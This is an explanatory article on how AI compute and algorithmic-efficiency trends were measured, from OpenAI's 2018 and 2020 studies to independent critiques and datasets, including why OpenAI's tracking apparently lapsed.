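# How the measurement of AI trends moved from OpenAI to independent research groups, 2020–2023

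## What did OpenAI measure in 2018, and how?

Researchers measure AI progress by tracking changes in how much computing power and data go into new systems, how efficiently the systems use them, and how well they perform. Around 2020 the best-known measurements came from OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT. In 2018 it published an estimate of the growth in computing power, and in 2020 a study of efficiency. OpenAI then stopped publishing such measurements. Researchers outside the AI companies took up the work, including those at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and in the group that became Epoch.

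Much of the independent groups' work built on one OpenAI blog post, *AI and compute*, published on 16 May 2018. In it, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Danny Hernandez estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. For decades, the usual measure of fast growth in computing had been Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

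### Why they counted compute

Amodei and Hernandez started from three inputs to AI progress: algorithms, data and compute (the computing power available for training). Algorithms and data are hard to track. Improvements in algorithms have no natural unit, and no common scale covers data as different as a set of labeled photographs and a game that a program plays against itself. Compute can be measured by counting arithmetic operations. Training a neural network means running examples through it and making small corrections to its many adjustable numbers each time. Almost all of that work is addition and multiplication, which anyone who knows the network's design can count.

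Hernandez was modest about what the count meant. Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, published a long interview in which Hernandez called AI progress one of the fuzziest things he had ever tried to measure. A company's accountants know its revenue and its costs, and he thought AI research was very far from having figures like that. In his view the 2018 work had left open whether compute mattered more than the other two inputs. It had established that compute was measurable and deserved attention, which moved the uncertainty onto algorithms and data. (His 2020 efficiency study then used compute as a yardstick for algorithms.)

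Amodei and Hernandez measured the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data center. They thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models were.

### The units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP it takes to train a model. Researchers normally count only the final training run, not failed attempts or trial versions.

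The totals are so large that OpenAI gave them in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 10^15 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI rounded this to 10^20 and compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. Amodei and Hernandez counted each addition or multiplication as one operation, regardless of numerical precision.

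Chip makers advertise a peak speed that real training runs never reach. Epoch AI defines utilization as the performance a run achieves divided by the peak performance. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, runs fall short because processors wait for data from memory, chips in a cluster wait for one another, and some calculations do not spread evenly over a chip's many cores.

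Doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Such growth appears as a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of compute against the date. If the line rises by b powers of ten a year, the doubling time is 0.301/b years, since 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. A doubling time of 3.4 months means b is about 1.06, so compute grows by a factor of about 11.5 a year, which OpenAI rounded to ten.

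### Fifteen systems

OpenAI's chart *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, at the top of the post, plots 15 systems and a fitted line. Amodei and Hernandez picked systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. Seven of the systems mainly do image recognition, three deal with language or speech, four play games, and one automatically searches for better network designs.

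The series begins with AlexNet, a neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced it. AlexNet beat earlier systems by a wide margin, and Hernandez credited it with starting the growth in compute that followed. The last two systems on the chart are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, programs from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind that learned board games by playing against themselves.

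Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. That is a little over 18 doublings, which would take just over five years at 3.4 months each, so the two headline figures are consistent. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same period.

The post gave slightly different numbers in its first days. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the day after the post, has the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, against 18 months for Moore's law. The caption already gave the fitted line as 3.43 months, so the later change to 3.4 was just rounding. Changing the Moore's law doubling time from 18 months to two years had more effect, reducing the comparison figure from 12-fold to seven-fold.

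Better chips account for only part of the rise. Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of it to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI divided the period into stages. From 2012 to 2014, researchers produced most results with one to eight graphics processors (GPUs, chips built for video games that also suit neural networks), each rated at 1 to 2 trillion operations a second. From 2014 to 2016, they produced the large results with 10 to 100 GPUs, each rated at 5 to 10 trillion. After that, researchers found ways to spread training over many more chips, such as processing very large batches of examples at once, and Google's purpose-built chips added speed.

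The sample has some oddities. DQN, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, came after AlexNet but used only 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's total, which hardly seems like a lot of compute for its time. Its point is early in the series and far below the fitted line, so it makes the slope steeper. For Neural Architecture Search, an automated search for network designs, OpenAI's figure of 22 petaflop/s-days covers the training of 12,800 separate networks, each of which took about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than AlexNet. Whether that counts as training "a single model" is debatable, though a laboratory that wanted the result had to train all of them.

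Amodei and Hernandez listed several important results that had needed little compute and left them off the chart. One was the transformer, the network design used in later language models. They estimated that training it in 2017 took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than their estimate for VGG, an image network from 2014. The trendline therefore describes the well-known work that used the most compute in that period, while much other important work used far less.

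### Counting operations

The first of OpenAI's two methods works from the design of the network. An example passes forward through the network to produce an answer, and then a backward pass works out how to correct each adjustable number. The calculation is:

training compute = (multiply-adds in one forward pass) × 2 × 3 × (examples in the dataset) × (passes through the dataset)

The factor of 2 accounts for the multiplication and the addition in each multiply-add. The factor of 3 accounts for the forward pass plus the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation. Epoch AI explains that the backward pass takes more because each layer requires one calculation for its own weights and another for the error signal passed back to the previous layer.

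For AlexNet, OpenAI took 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, 1.2 million images and 90 passes through the dataset. The stated result is 470 × 10^15 operations, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. (The inputs as printed multiply to 486 × 10^15, or 0.0056; OpenAI probably rounded them for display.)

This method is quick and quite accurate when a paper gives the number of operations in a forward pass. Amodei and Hernandez could use it for most of their systems. If the paper doesn't give this number, someone has to calculate it layer by layer, by hand or with software, and many papers leave out details needed to do so.

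### Multiplying chips by time

The second method ignores the network and looks at the hardware:

training compute = (number of chips) × (peak speed of each chip) × (training time) × (utilization)

"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the AlexNet paper, reports that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card has a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. Multiplying the two cards' combined peak speed by 5.5 days and an assumed utilization of 33% gives about 500 × 10^15 operations, which OpenAI reported as 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

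These two estimates for AlexNet have no inputs in common, and they differ by 7%. That is good evidence for the one guessed number in the second method. If one divides the counted operations by what the two cards could have done at full speed in 5.5 days, the utilization comes out at 31%, close to the 33% that OpenAI assumed. Amodei and Hernandez computed both figures wherever they could, as a consistency check, and the post has four more such pairs:

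| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chips × time (petaflop/s-days) | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.41 |

Some of the printed results don't match their inputs. The inputs for the Seq2Seq count multiply to 0.13, not the printed 0.085, and those for VGG's chip time multiply to 0.10, not 0.12. These differences are too small to see on a chart that covers more than seven powers of ten.

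### How large the errors were

OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3. Errors of that size have a limited effect on the trend because the rise is so large. If the AlexNet figure were three times too low and the AlphaGo Zero figure three times too high, the true rise would be about 33,000-fold, and the doubling time between those two points would lengthen from 3.4 months to about 4.1. Errors in the opposite direction would shorten it to 2.9 months, and both results are far below two years.

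Utilization was the main source of error in the second method, and later evidence suggests that OpenAI's guess of 33% was sensible. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large training runs on many chips. In its own tests of image networks on single GPUs, Epoch AI observed 30 to 75%. A run at 75% would have used 2.3 times as much compute as OpenAI's assumption implies, which is still within the stated margin.

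A few estimates required larger assumptions. Google's paper on neural machine translation described a training run on 96 GPUs for nine days, or roughly 2.5 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez wanted the figure for Google's production system, which was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times. That implies 10 to 100 times as much compute. They multiplied by the geometric mean of that range, about 32, to get 79 petaflop/s-days. That step alone could be off by a factor of three in either direction, not counting any error in utilization.

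### What a laboratory could supply

Most of this was arithmetic that an outsider could do with the published papers. But Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that OpenAI, or an AI research lab generally, was the best place for such work. He said that a forecaster's scarcest resource was time with experts, and that AI experts were especially hard to reach.

Amodei and Hernandez based their standard assumptions of 33% utilization for GPUs and 17% for CPUs on OpenAI's own experience of training models. They used a more specific figure when they had one from speaking to a paper's author or because the work had taken place at OpenAI. In most cases they also confirmed their estimates with the papers' authors, some of whom could not release the missing details publicly.

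Some of those authors were colleagues of the people who made the measurements, or were those people themselves. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, was an author of both AlexNet and Seq2Seq. Amodei had worked on Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system from the Chinese company Baidu. OpenAI assumed a utilization of 50% for that system. In this case an outsider could have found the same number, because *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) had reported that training on 16 GPUs ran at about half of peak speed. Another point on the chart was OpenAI's own bot for one-against-one matches of the video game Dota 2. A month later, OpenAI (2018) described a larger successor, which trained on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores.

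Readers without such access have to take part of the result on trust. The post contains worked calculations for 11 of the 15 systems, but none for GoogleNet, the Dota bot, AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero marks the upper end of the 300,000-fold rise, which implies that it took roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days, but readers cannot retrace OpenAI's calculation. AI Impacts repeated the findings but noted that it had not verified the calculations. OpenAI did publish its two methods for estimating compute, and *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reused both for a much larger dataset.

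### What OpenAI expected next

Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips in a training run, and physics to limit the efficiency of each chip. They wrote that past trends were not enough to predict how long this one would last. Still, they thought it could continue for several more years, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term.

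OpenAI had both technical and financial reasons to think that training runs could keep growing. Many start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI, and researchers could combine several of the new ways to train in parallel. OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware with a purchase price in the single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware. Companies also used most of their neural-network computing to run finished models rather than to train them, so they had many chips they could switch to training if it became more valuable. Hernandez later illustrated the scale by saying that Google had once calculated it would have to double its data centers if perhaps a fifth of searches became voice searches.

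Spending that grew tenfold a year would rise from five million dollars to the trillion-dollar ceiling, a factor of 200,000, in a little over five years. Cheaper chips would delay this, but not by much at the pace of Moore's law. "Several more years" was therefore a reasonable forecast on OpenAI's own figures, but a decade would not have been.

Hernandez considered the result only a modest reason to expect faster AI progress. He pointed out that if compute had been driving the advances, an end to the trend would slow them. The post concluded that work to address safety and malicious uses of AI should begin at once, because a reasonable chance of rapid gains was enough to justify preparing for them.

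### The 2019 addendum

In 2019 OpenAI extended the series backward with an addendum covering roughly ten older systems. Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Sutskever joined the original authors to write it. The oldest system was the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. Others included TD-Gammon, which played backgammon, and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits.

OpenAI used the same method for systems from before 2012, but with more guesswork, because old papers often left out details of the computer and machines differed more from one another than modern GPUs do. Where possible, the team rebuilt the old models in software and counted the operations automatically. Even so, it aimed only to get the order of magnitude right.

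In the longer series, training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, in step with Moore's law, and about every 3.4 months after that. The team found little trace of the "AI winters", the slumps in funding and enthusiasm for the field. They thought early growth was probably slow because of both the limits of the available machines and how much people were willing to spend on larger experiments. The series covers only systems that learn from data, so it leaves out expert systems, programs of hand-written rules that attracted much of the investment in the earlier decades.

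Unlike the 2018 post, the addendum gave governments specific advice, which was to consider more funding for academic research because some kinds of AI research were becoming more expensive. OpenAI had already argued for this in testimony to Congress that year, and had proposed shared computing clusters to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for testing the safety of AI systems. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues, "I want academics to have particle accelerators too." His reason was that as the gap in compute widened, academics and company researchers would lose the ability to check each other's results.

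## How did outside researchers test OpenAI's trend before 2022?

Outside researchers began to examine OpenAI's trend within weeks, but at first they had no figures of their own. In 2018 the research group AI Impacts, which had repeated OpenAI's results without checking them, published two guest posts about the trend, one by Ryan Carey and one by Ben Garfinkel. Both men were research fellows at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They accepted OpenAI's doubling time and asked what followed from it, and both thanked Hernandez for discussions or comments.

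### How long could anyone pay for it?

In July 2018 Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when the largest training run would cost more than any company or government could spend:

years left = log₁₀(spending limit ÷ current cost) × (years for the cost to rise tenfold)

The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year. The price of a computation had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but recently only every 12 years. From these rates, Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

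Carey used $10 million as the current cost, a rough figure for AlphaGo Zero that included preliminary experiments. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said that the hardware cost up to $35 million, but DeepMind also used it for other projects. Renting the chips for the final run at Google's public price would have cost about $35 million, and Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that.

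The spending limit was $20 billion for a company, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government it was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share spent on the Manhattan Project. Within these limits, companies could sustain the trend for 3.7 to 4.6 years and the government for 4.9 to 6. Specialized chips that made computation another 1,000 times cheaper would add three to four years. Carey's range was therefore 3.5 to 10 years, which meant the trend would end between early 2022 and mid-2028.

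Carey's calculation contains a small error. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, a tenfold rise takes 0.97 years, so there are 1.03 tenfold rises in a year, but Carey's formula uses 0.97. Correcting this shortens the company limit to 3.5–4.2 years and the government limit to 4.5–5.5 years. Errors in the dollar figures also matter little because growth is so fast. If AlphaGo Zero had cost three times as much as Carey thought, the limits would be reached only about half a year sooner.

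Carey's range cast doubt on OpenAI's public forecast. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five years with proven hardware technology. By Carey's estimate, companies would have fallen behind the trend by then, and the government could have kept up for at most another year. CSET made a fuller version of this cost argument in 2022.

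Training costs later rose more slowly than Carey's calculation assumed. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, and found a tenfold rise about every two years. Many of these systems were not the largest of their time, so the result only indirectly tests Carey's calculation.

### Did more compute mean faster progress?

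Carey also asked how far the trend could go before the money ran out. He compared it with estimates of the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, which had a median of about 7 million petaflop/s-days. Carey put AlphaGo Zero at 1,860, so the trend would take about three and a half years to pass the median. But the estimates ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already exceeded, to 7 × 10^13, which was out of reach. That range is too wide to be much help in predicting when AI might match people.

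In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (December 2018), Garfinkel argued that OpenAI's chart was more naturally read as a sign that very capable AI was further away than people had thought, though many readers had taken it to mean the reverse. People had already seen how much AI had improved. If compute had driven that improvement and had grown much faster than they realized, then each increase in compute had produced less improvement than they realized. The growth was also harder to sustain than they had assumed.

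Anyone who had assumed that compute grew at the pace of Moore's law would have counted fewer than three doublings between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, instead of OpenAI's 18. They would have to divide their estimate of progress per doubling by about six.

Garfinkel pointed out that people usually treat fast-growing research costs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that their spending grows exponentially while the flow of new drugs stays steady. Garfinkel argued that anyone who treats AI differently should explain why. One possible explanation was that AI would become far more capable once it had about as much computing power as a human brain. Supporting that explanation would take a trustworthy estimate of the threshold, evidence that compute would reach it before growth stopped, and a reason to think that compute was nearly all that was missing. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could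 make a convincing case for all three.

*On AI and Compute*, a blog post from March 2019, replied to both authors. It treated an AI system's capability as the product of its compute and the quality of its algorithms. Someone who learns that compute is higher than expected must think less of the algorithms only if they already know the capability precisely. Otherwise, the systems may be more capable than they looked. The post granted that Garfinkel's reading was probably the right default. The two sides disagreed about how well anyone could judge the capability of AI systems in 2018, and neither had measured it.

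Garfinkel also noted that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects. Those data are useful for predicting progress if it depends mainly on what the richest team can do, but of little use if it depends on how much compute a typical talented researcher has.

### The price of better performance

In July 2020, a team led by Neil Thompson of MIT published measurements of how performance improved with more computation. For *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) searched 1,058 papers for results on standard tests and the computation used to achieve them. They had enough data for image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and finding names in text.

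The researchers measured computation in two ways. The first was the number of operations in a single pass through the network, which is only one factor in training compute. The second, which they called hardware burden, was OpenAI's calculation from chips and training time without the adjustment for utilization, so it overstates the number of operations the chips performed.

Thompson and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the error rate against the logarithm of computation. They defined performance as the inverse of the error rate, so a slope of −1/α means that computation rises as performance to the power α. For ImageNet, an image-classification test, the slope using operations per pass was −0.11, so α was about 9. Halving the error rate would therefore take about 500 (2^9) times as much computation. The 95% confidence interval for α ran from 7 to 13.9, and computation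 explained 43% of the variation in performance.

In theory the exponent could be as low as 4. The number of adjustable values in the network has to grow with the number of training examples, and the computation needed for training is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows at least as the square of the data. Error falls at best with the square root of the data, so halving it takes at least four times the data and 16 times the computation. Thompson and colleagues took the much larger exponents seen in practice as a sign that there was room for more efficient methods.

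They also projected the cost of reaching lower error rates on the hardware of 2020. The table gives the results for hardware burden, using the more optimistic of their two formulas:

| Test | Models found | Models with hardware data | Exponent | Error rate, 2020 → target | Cost, 2020 → target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (image classification) | 166 | 43 | about 14 | 11.5% → 5% | $10^6 → $10^11 |
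| MS COCO (object detection) | 95 | 33 | about 50 | 46.7% → 30% | $10^6 → $10^15 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (question answering) | 60 | 16 | 7.7 | 4.6% → 2% | $10^5 → $10^7 |
| CoNLL 2003 (names in text) | 40 | 13 | about 50 | 6.5% → 2% | $10^5 → $10^35 |
| WMT 2014 (English to French) | 33 | 13 | about 50 | 54.4% → 30% | $10^4 → $10^15 |

These figures depend heavily on the choice of exponent and formula. The $100 billion estimate for ImageNet uses an exponent of 14. With the exponent of 9 from the other measure, the same improvement would take about 1,800 times as much computation instead of 100,000 times, and cost roughly $2 billion. The second formula, which makes computation grow exponentially with performance, fitted the data about equally well but gave a cost of $10^19. The exponents are also uncertain because three of the five come from 16 or fewer models.

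Thompson and colleagues used the projected costs to show how much more efficient hardware and algorithms would have to become, and did not expect anyone to spend that much. One of their own checks suggests that the gap was less daunting than those costs made it seem. When they added a time trend to the ImageNet regression, three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, 15 years of better algorithms would be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase, though the team was unsure whether the estimate held for the best models.

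The study gave Garfinkel's argument some support, because it found steeply diminishing returns on most of the tests. It could not show whether OpenAI's trend had continued, because Thompson and colleagues still used OpenAI's figure of tenfold a year for the growth of compute.

### Had the trend already ended?

The first direct test came in April 2021, almost three years after OpenAI's post. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to OpenAI's chart and concluded that the trend had ended around when OpenAI published it. The compute of the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. By then, a model on the trendline would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Lyzhov estimated that such a model would cost $0.2 billion to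 $1.5 billion.

According to Sevilla and colleagues, Lyzhov added seven models to OpenAI's data. The largest model of 2020, GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Sevilla and colleagues summarized Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years.

Lyzhov posted the calculations in the comments below the article, where readers disputed the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. An earlier estimate had put AlphaStar at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have kept the trend roughly on course. It assumed that 600 versions of the program had each trained for 14 days. Lyzhov thought this misread DeepMind's announcement and that the whole process had probably taken 14 days. Using a later DeepMind paper, Lyzhov got 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. Another reader pointed out that Lyzhov had confused single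 chips with boards that hold several, and corrected the figure to 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The highest and lowest estimates for AlphaStar differ by a factor of 40, far more than the factor of 2 to 3 that OpenAI had aimed for. OpenAI had confirmed most of its estimates with the papers' authors, while Lyzhov and the readers had to interpret an ambiguous announcement. Like OpenAI, Lyzhov assumed 33% utilization, but took the figure from memory of other publications. The correction didn't change the conclusion, because it moved AlphaStar further below AlphaGo Zero.

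The choice of starting point matters more. GPT-3, released in May 2020, used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, released 31 months earlier in October 2017, which implies a doubling time of almost four and a half years. But GPT-3 used about 35 times as much compute as Google's translation system, the largest 2016 system on OpenAI's chart at 79 petaflop/s-days, and starting there gives a doubling time of under nine months. OpenAI's figure for the translation system was one of its least certain, but even if it were off by a factor of three in either direction, the doubling time would still be between 6 and 13 months.

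Lyzhov's own extrapolation also suggests that AlphaGo Zero was an outlier. If OpenAI's trend line had passed through AlphaGo Zero, a model on the line in April 2021 would have needed over 3,000 times GPT-3's compute. Lyzhov's figure was 100 times, which puts AlphaGo Zero about 30 times above the line. AlphaGo Zero made growth up to 2018 look faster because it came near the end of OpenAI's series, and it made growth after 2018 look slower because Lyzhov's comparison started with it.

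Sevilla and colleagues later checked how much AlphaGo Zero affected the trend in record-setting models, those trained with more compute than any model before them. For 2016 to 2022, their table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, and 7.5 months without them. (Their text gives the first figure as a year, and they do not explain the difference.) The trend line also fitted much better without the two models, explaining 93% of the variation instead of 66%. Lyzhov was therefore right that doubling every 3.4 months had stopped, but the near-standstill was mostly an effect of measuring from AlphaGo Zero.

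### No dataset of their own

With a longer list of models, the estimated trend would have depended less on any single model, but none of these authors kept such a list up to date. Carey and Garfinkel relied on OpenAI's figures. *On AI and Compute* assumed that the trend had continued "for lack of good data" and asked for newer figures on compute and cost. Thompson and colleagues collected results for a single study and could not determine the hardware burden of most of the models they found. Lyzhov had a handful of estimates, which could be corrected in a comment thread.

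In the same month as Lyzhov's post, Jaime Sevilla asked online for volunteers to spend an hour a week entering AI systems into a shared spreadsheet. In the request, *Parameter count of ML systems through time?* (2021), he thanked Girish Sastry, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 addendum, for his help. Sevilla's project began with parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, because papers usually report them or give enough detail to estimate them. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* describes the result, a public dataset of 139 systems from 1952 to 2021.

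## Why did OpenAI stop publishing its own trend analyses after 2020?

OpenAI does not appear to have explained why it stopped publishing trend analyses. The most likely reason is that a small team turned to more promising research, and several of its members then left before anyone resumed the analyses. This is an inference from dates and from the researchers' remarks on other subjects. When OpenAI published its efficiency study in May 2020, it was planning to do more measurement.

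### The abandoned tracker

The study, by Hernandez and Tom Brown, found that by 2019 researchers could train a network to AlexNet's level with 44 times less compute than in 2012. OpenAI ended the study by promising to "start tracking efficiency SOTAs publicly". SOTA, or "state of the art", here meant the least compute anyone had needed to reach a fixed level of performance. OpenAI would begin with ImageNet and WMT14, a standard translation test, and might add others later. It suspected it had missed some records and asked researchers to send them in.

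Hernandez and Brown wanted a running record of efficiency gains because they had only a few data points on a few tasks and could not tell whether other tasks would show similar gains. Systematic measurement could settle whether AI had an algorithmic counterpart to Moore's law, which they called a highly interesting open question. They also wanted to draw attention to good results that used little compute, many of which came from universities, because efficient methods were promising candidates for scaling up. They expected the measurements to be easy because researchers already record how a model's performance rises during training, which shows how much compute it took to reach any given level.

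The tracker, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), was a set of tables on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and data. Its metadata show that OpenAI created it on 13 April 2020 and last changed it on 1 June 2020, weeks after announcing it. It had 12 entries at four levels of performance, two for images and two for translation, and the newest entries were for systems from May 2019. A stored copy has the same 12 entries as the announcement, and its "analysis" folder, where OpenAI had asked contributors to put their calculations, contains only a placeholder.

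Nobody corrected the mistakes in the tables either. The tracker gives January dates for four systems whose linked papers came out in other months: ResNet-50, an image network (December 2015), Seq2Seq (September 2014), Google's translation system (September 2016) and the transformer (June 2017). It also lists a tenfold saving in compute between ResNet-50 and a later network, EfficientNet, but its own figures of 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days imply a saving of almost 23-fold.

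Perhaps few researchers submitted anything. By January 2025, GitHub users had copied the repository 27 times, which is usually the first step in proposing a change. But it had no open issues, a count that on GitHub normally includes proposed changes awaiting an answer. OpenAI therefore probably had no backlog of unanswered submissions, though it may have closed some without accepting them.

The tracker also seems to have depended on Hernandez alone. Anyone who wanted to suggest a new test had to write to his own email address. He told Koehler and colleagues that his job at OpenAI had never had a job description. He said he had started doing the work and talked more and more often with someone at the company who eventually became his manager. Work that began this informally could have stopped without anyone deciding to end it.

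### The Foresight team

According to Koehler and colleagues, both trend studies came from OpenAI's Foresight team, one of several safety teams at the company. People sometimes credit the policy team instead. Hernandez said that Foresight consisted mostly of former physicists, who wanted to understand the science behind machine learning and the large trends in the field. In his view, most other researchers were mainly trying to set performance records.

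OpenAI's Foresight and policy teams were easy to confuse. The efficiency study ended with an invitation to apply to the "Foresight or Policy team". Jack Clark, then head of policy, had co-written the 2019 addendum, and both he and Brockman had testified about AI before congressional committees. Foresight produced the measurements and answered technical questions, and the policy team used the results to argue that governments should measure AI progress themselves.

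The trend studies were only part of Foresight's work. Hernandez described two other papers from the team. *How AI Training Scales* (2018) introduced a quantity that researchers can measure on any training task to predict how many chips can usefully work on it at once, and found that more complex tasks can use more chips. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that as a language model gets bigger, its ability to predict text improves smoothly enough to forecast.

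In May 2020 the team was still growing. Hernandez said it badly needed research engineers, who build the software for running many experiments quickly. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI had already decided to wind down the measurements when it announced the tracker.

### Who left, and when

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably focus more on research and less on products. OpenAI did not name the colleagues, but commenters in a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, collected names. Clark had announced his departure on Twitter. One commenter shared a report that Brown, Sam McCandlish and Tom Henighan had also left. Another later estimated that 90% of the people discussed in the thread were working at Anthropic.

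These accounts are second-hand, but if they are right, much of the group behind the trend work left at about the same time. Amodei had co-written the 2018 post, Clark the addendum and Brown the efficiency study. McCandlish and Henighan had both worked on Foresight's research. Hernandez also moved to Anthropic at some point, though the thread does not mention him. Sutskever, who also co-wrote the addendum, stayed until 2024, but as OpenAI's chief scientist he was very unlikely to maintain a table of efficiency records.

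The departures came too late to explain why OpenAI stopped updating the tracker, since it made the last change almost seven months before the announcement. Some of the group may have lost interest while planning to leave, but there is no direct evidence of this.

The timing of staff departures fits the end of the larger studies better. OpenAI published one in May 2018, an addendum in 2019 and another study in May 2020. At that pace, the next would have come out in 2021, when few of the people who knew how to do the work were still at the company.

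Hernandez kept following the trends at Anthropic. In *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he divided the growth in training compute from 2012 to 2018 into a roughly 40,000-fold rise from higher spending and an eightfold rise from cheaper hardware. Multiplied together, these give 320,000, close to OpenAI's original figure of 300,000. He thought that growth in spending on the largest models had since slowed from about eightfold a year to between twofold and fourfold. These were rough estimates given in conversation, and he did not present them as a new series. When he discussed the trends, he did not say why OpenAI's series had ended, and by then his research was on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

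### Did commercial interests stop the work?

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that shared its research, but by 2020 it was becoming a business. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of a critical magazine profile from February 2020, describes how OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in early 2019, with investors' returns capped at 100 times their investment, and soon afterward accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. The summary also says OpenAI had become more secretive, keeping some projects quiet, having employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidding them to talk to the press.

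The timing supports a commercial explanation. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 and, according to OpenAI, soon launched its first commercial product, a service that let customers use its models over the internet. The last change to the tracker came in the same few weeks. A company with a product to sell has a greater incentive to keep its costs private and less reason to spend researchers' time on public tables.

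But the tracker did not require OpenAI to reveal any secrets. None of its 12 entries was an OpenAI model, and Hernandez had obtained most of the image figures by retraining publicly available versions of other people's networks. OpenAI had also published the efficiency study about a year after it set up the for-profit arm and accepted Microsoft's investment. At the end of 2020 it promised to keep publishing research on AI's impact, independently of its immediate product goals, though it did not mention the trend series.

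Secrecy would have been a bigger obstacle to updating the 2018 compute chart, because OpenAI was now training some of the largest models itself. But outsiders had enough information to add GPT-3 to the chart in 2021. The best-known case of OpenAI withholding such information was GPT-4 in March 2023, almost three years after the last change to the tracker.

By 2023, people inside AI companies found it harder to discuss these subjects. Hernandez told Clearer Thinking that spending was difficult to estimate because so much of the information was private. When the interviewer asked whether developers would run out of training data, he said parts of such a forecast were difficult to talk about because a solution would be very valuable for the models' capabilities. In 2020 he had called an AI laboratory the best place to do this kind of research because of its access to experts. He still worked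 at one in 2023, but that access came with limits on what he could say.

Miles Brundage described stronger limits when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He had led the team working on how OpenAI and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported his complaint that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Brundage had worked there for more than six years, so some of the restrictions could date from around 2020, but the article gave no dates. His complaint is good evidence of conditions shortly before he left, but weak evidence about why a table of image networks went without updates in the summer of 2020.

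Brundage also thought he would be more convincing outside the industry, because people often dismissed warnings about AI as hype when they came from within it. He planned to work on assessing and forecasting AI progress, among other subjects. According to Meyer, OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models, but he had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to.

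### The turn to scaling laws

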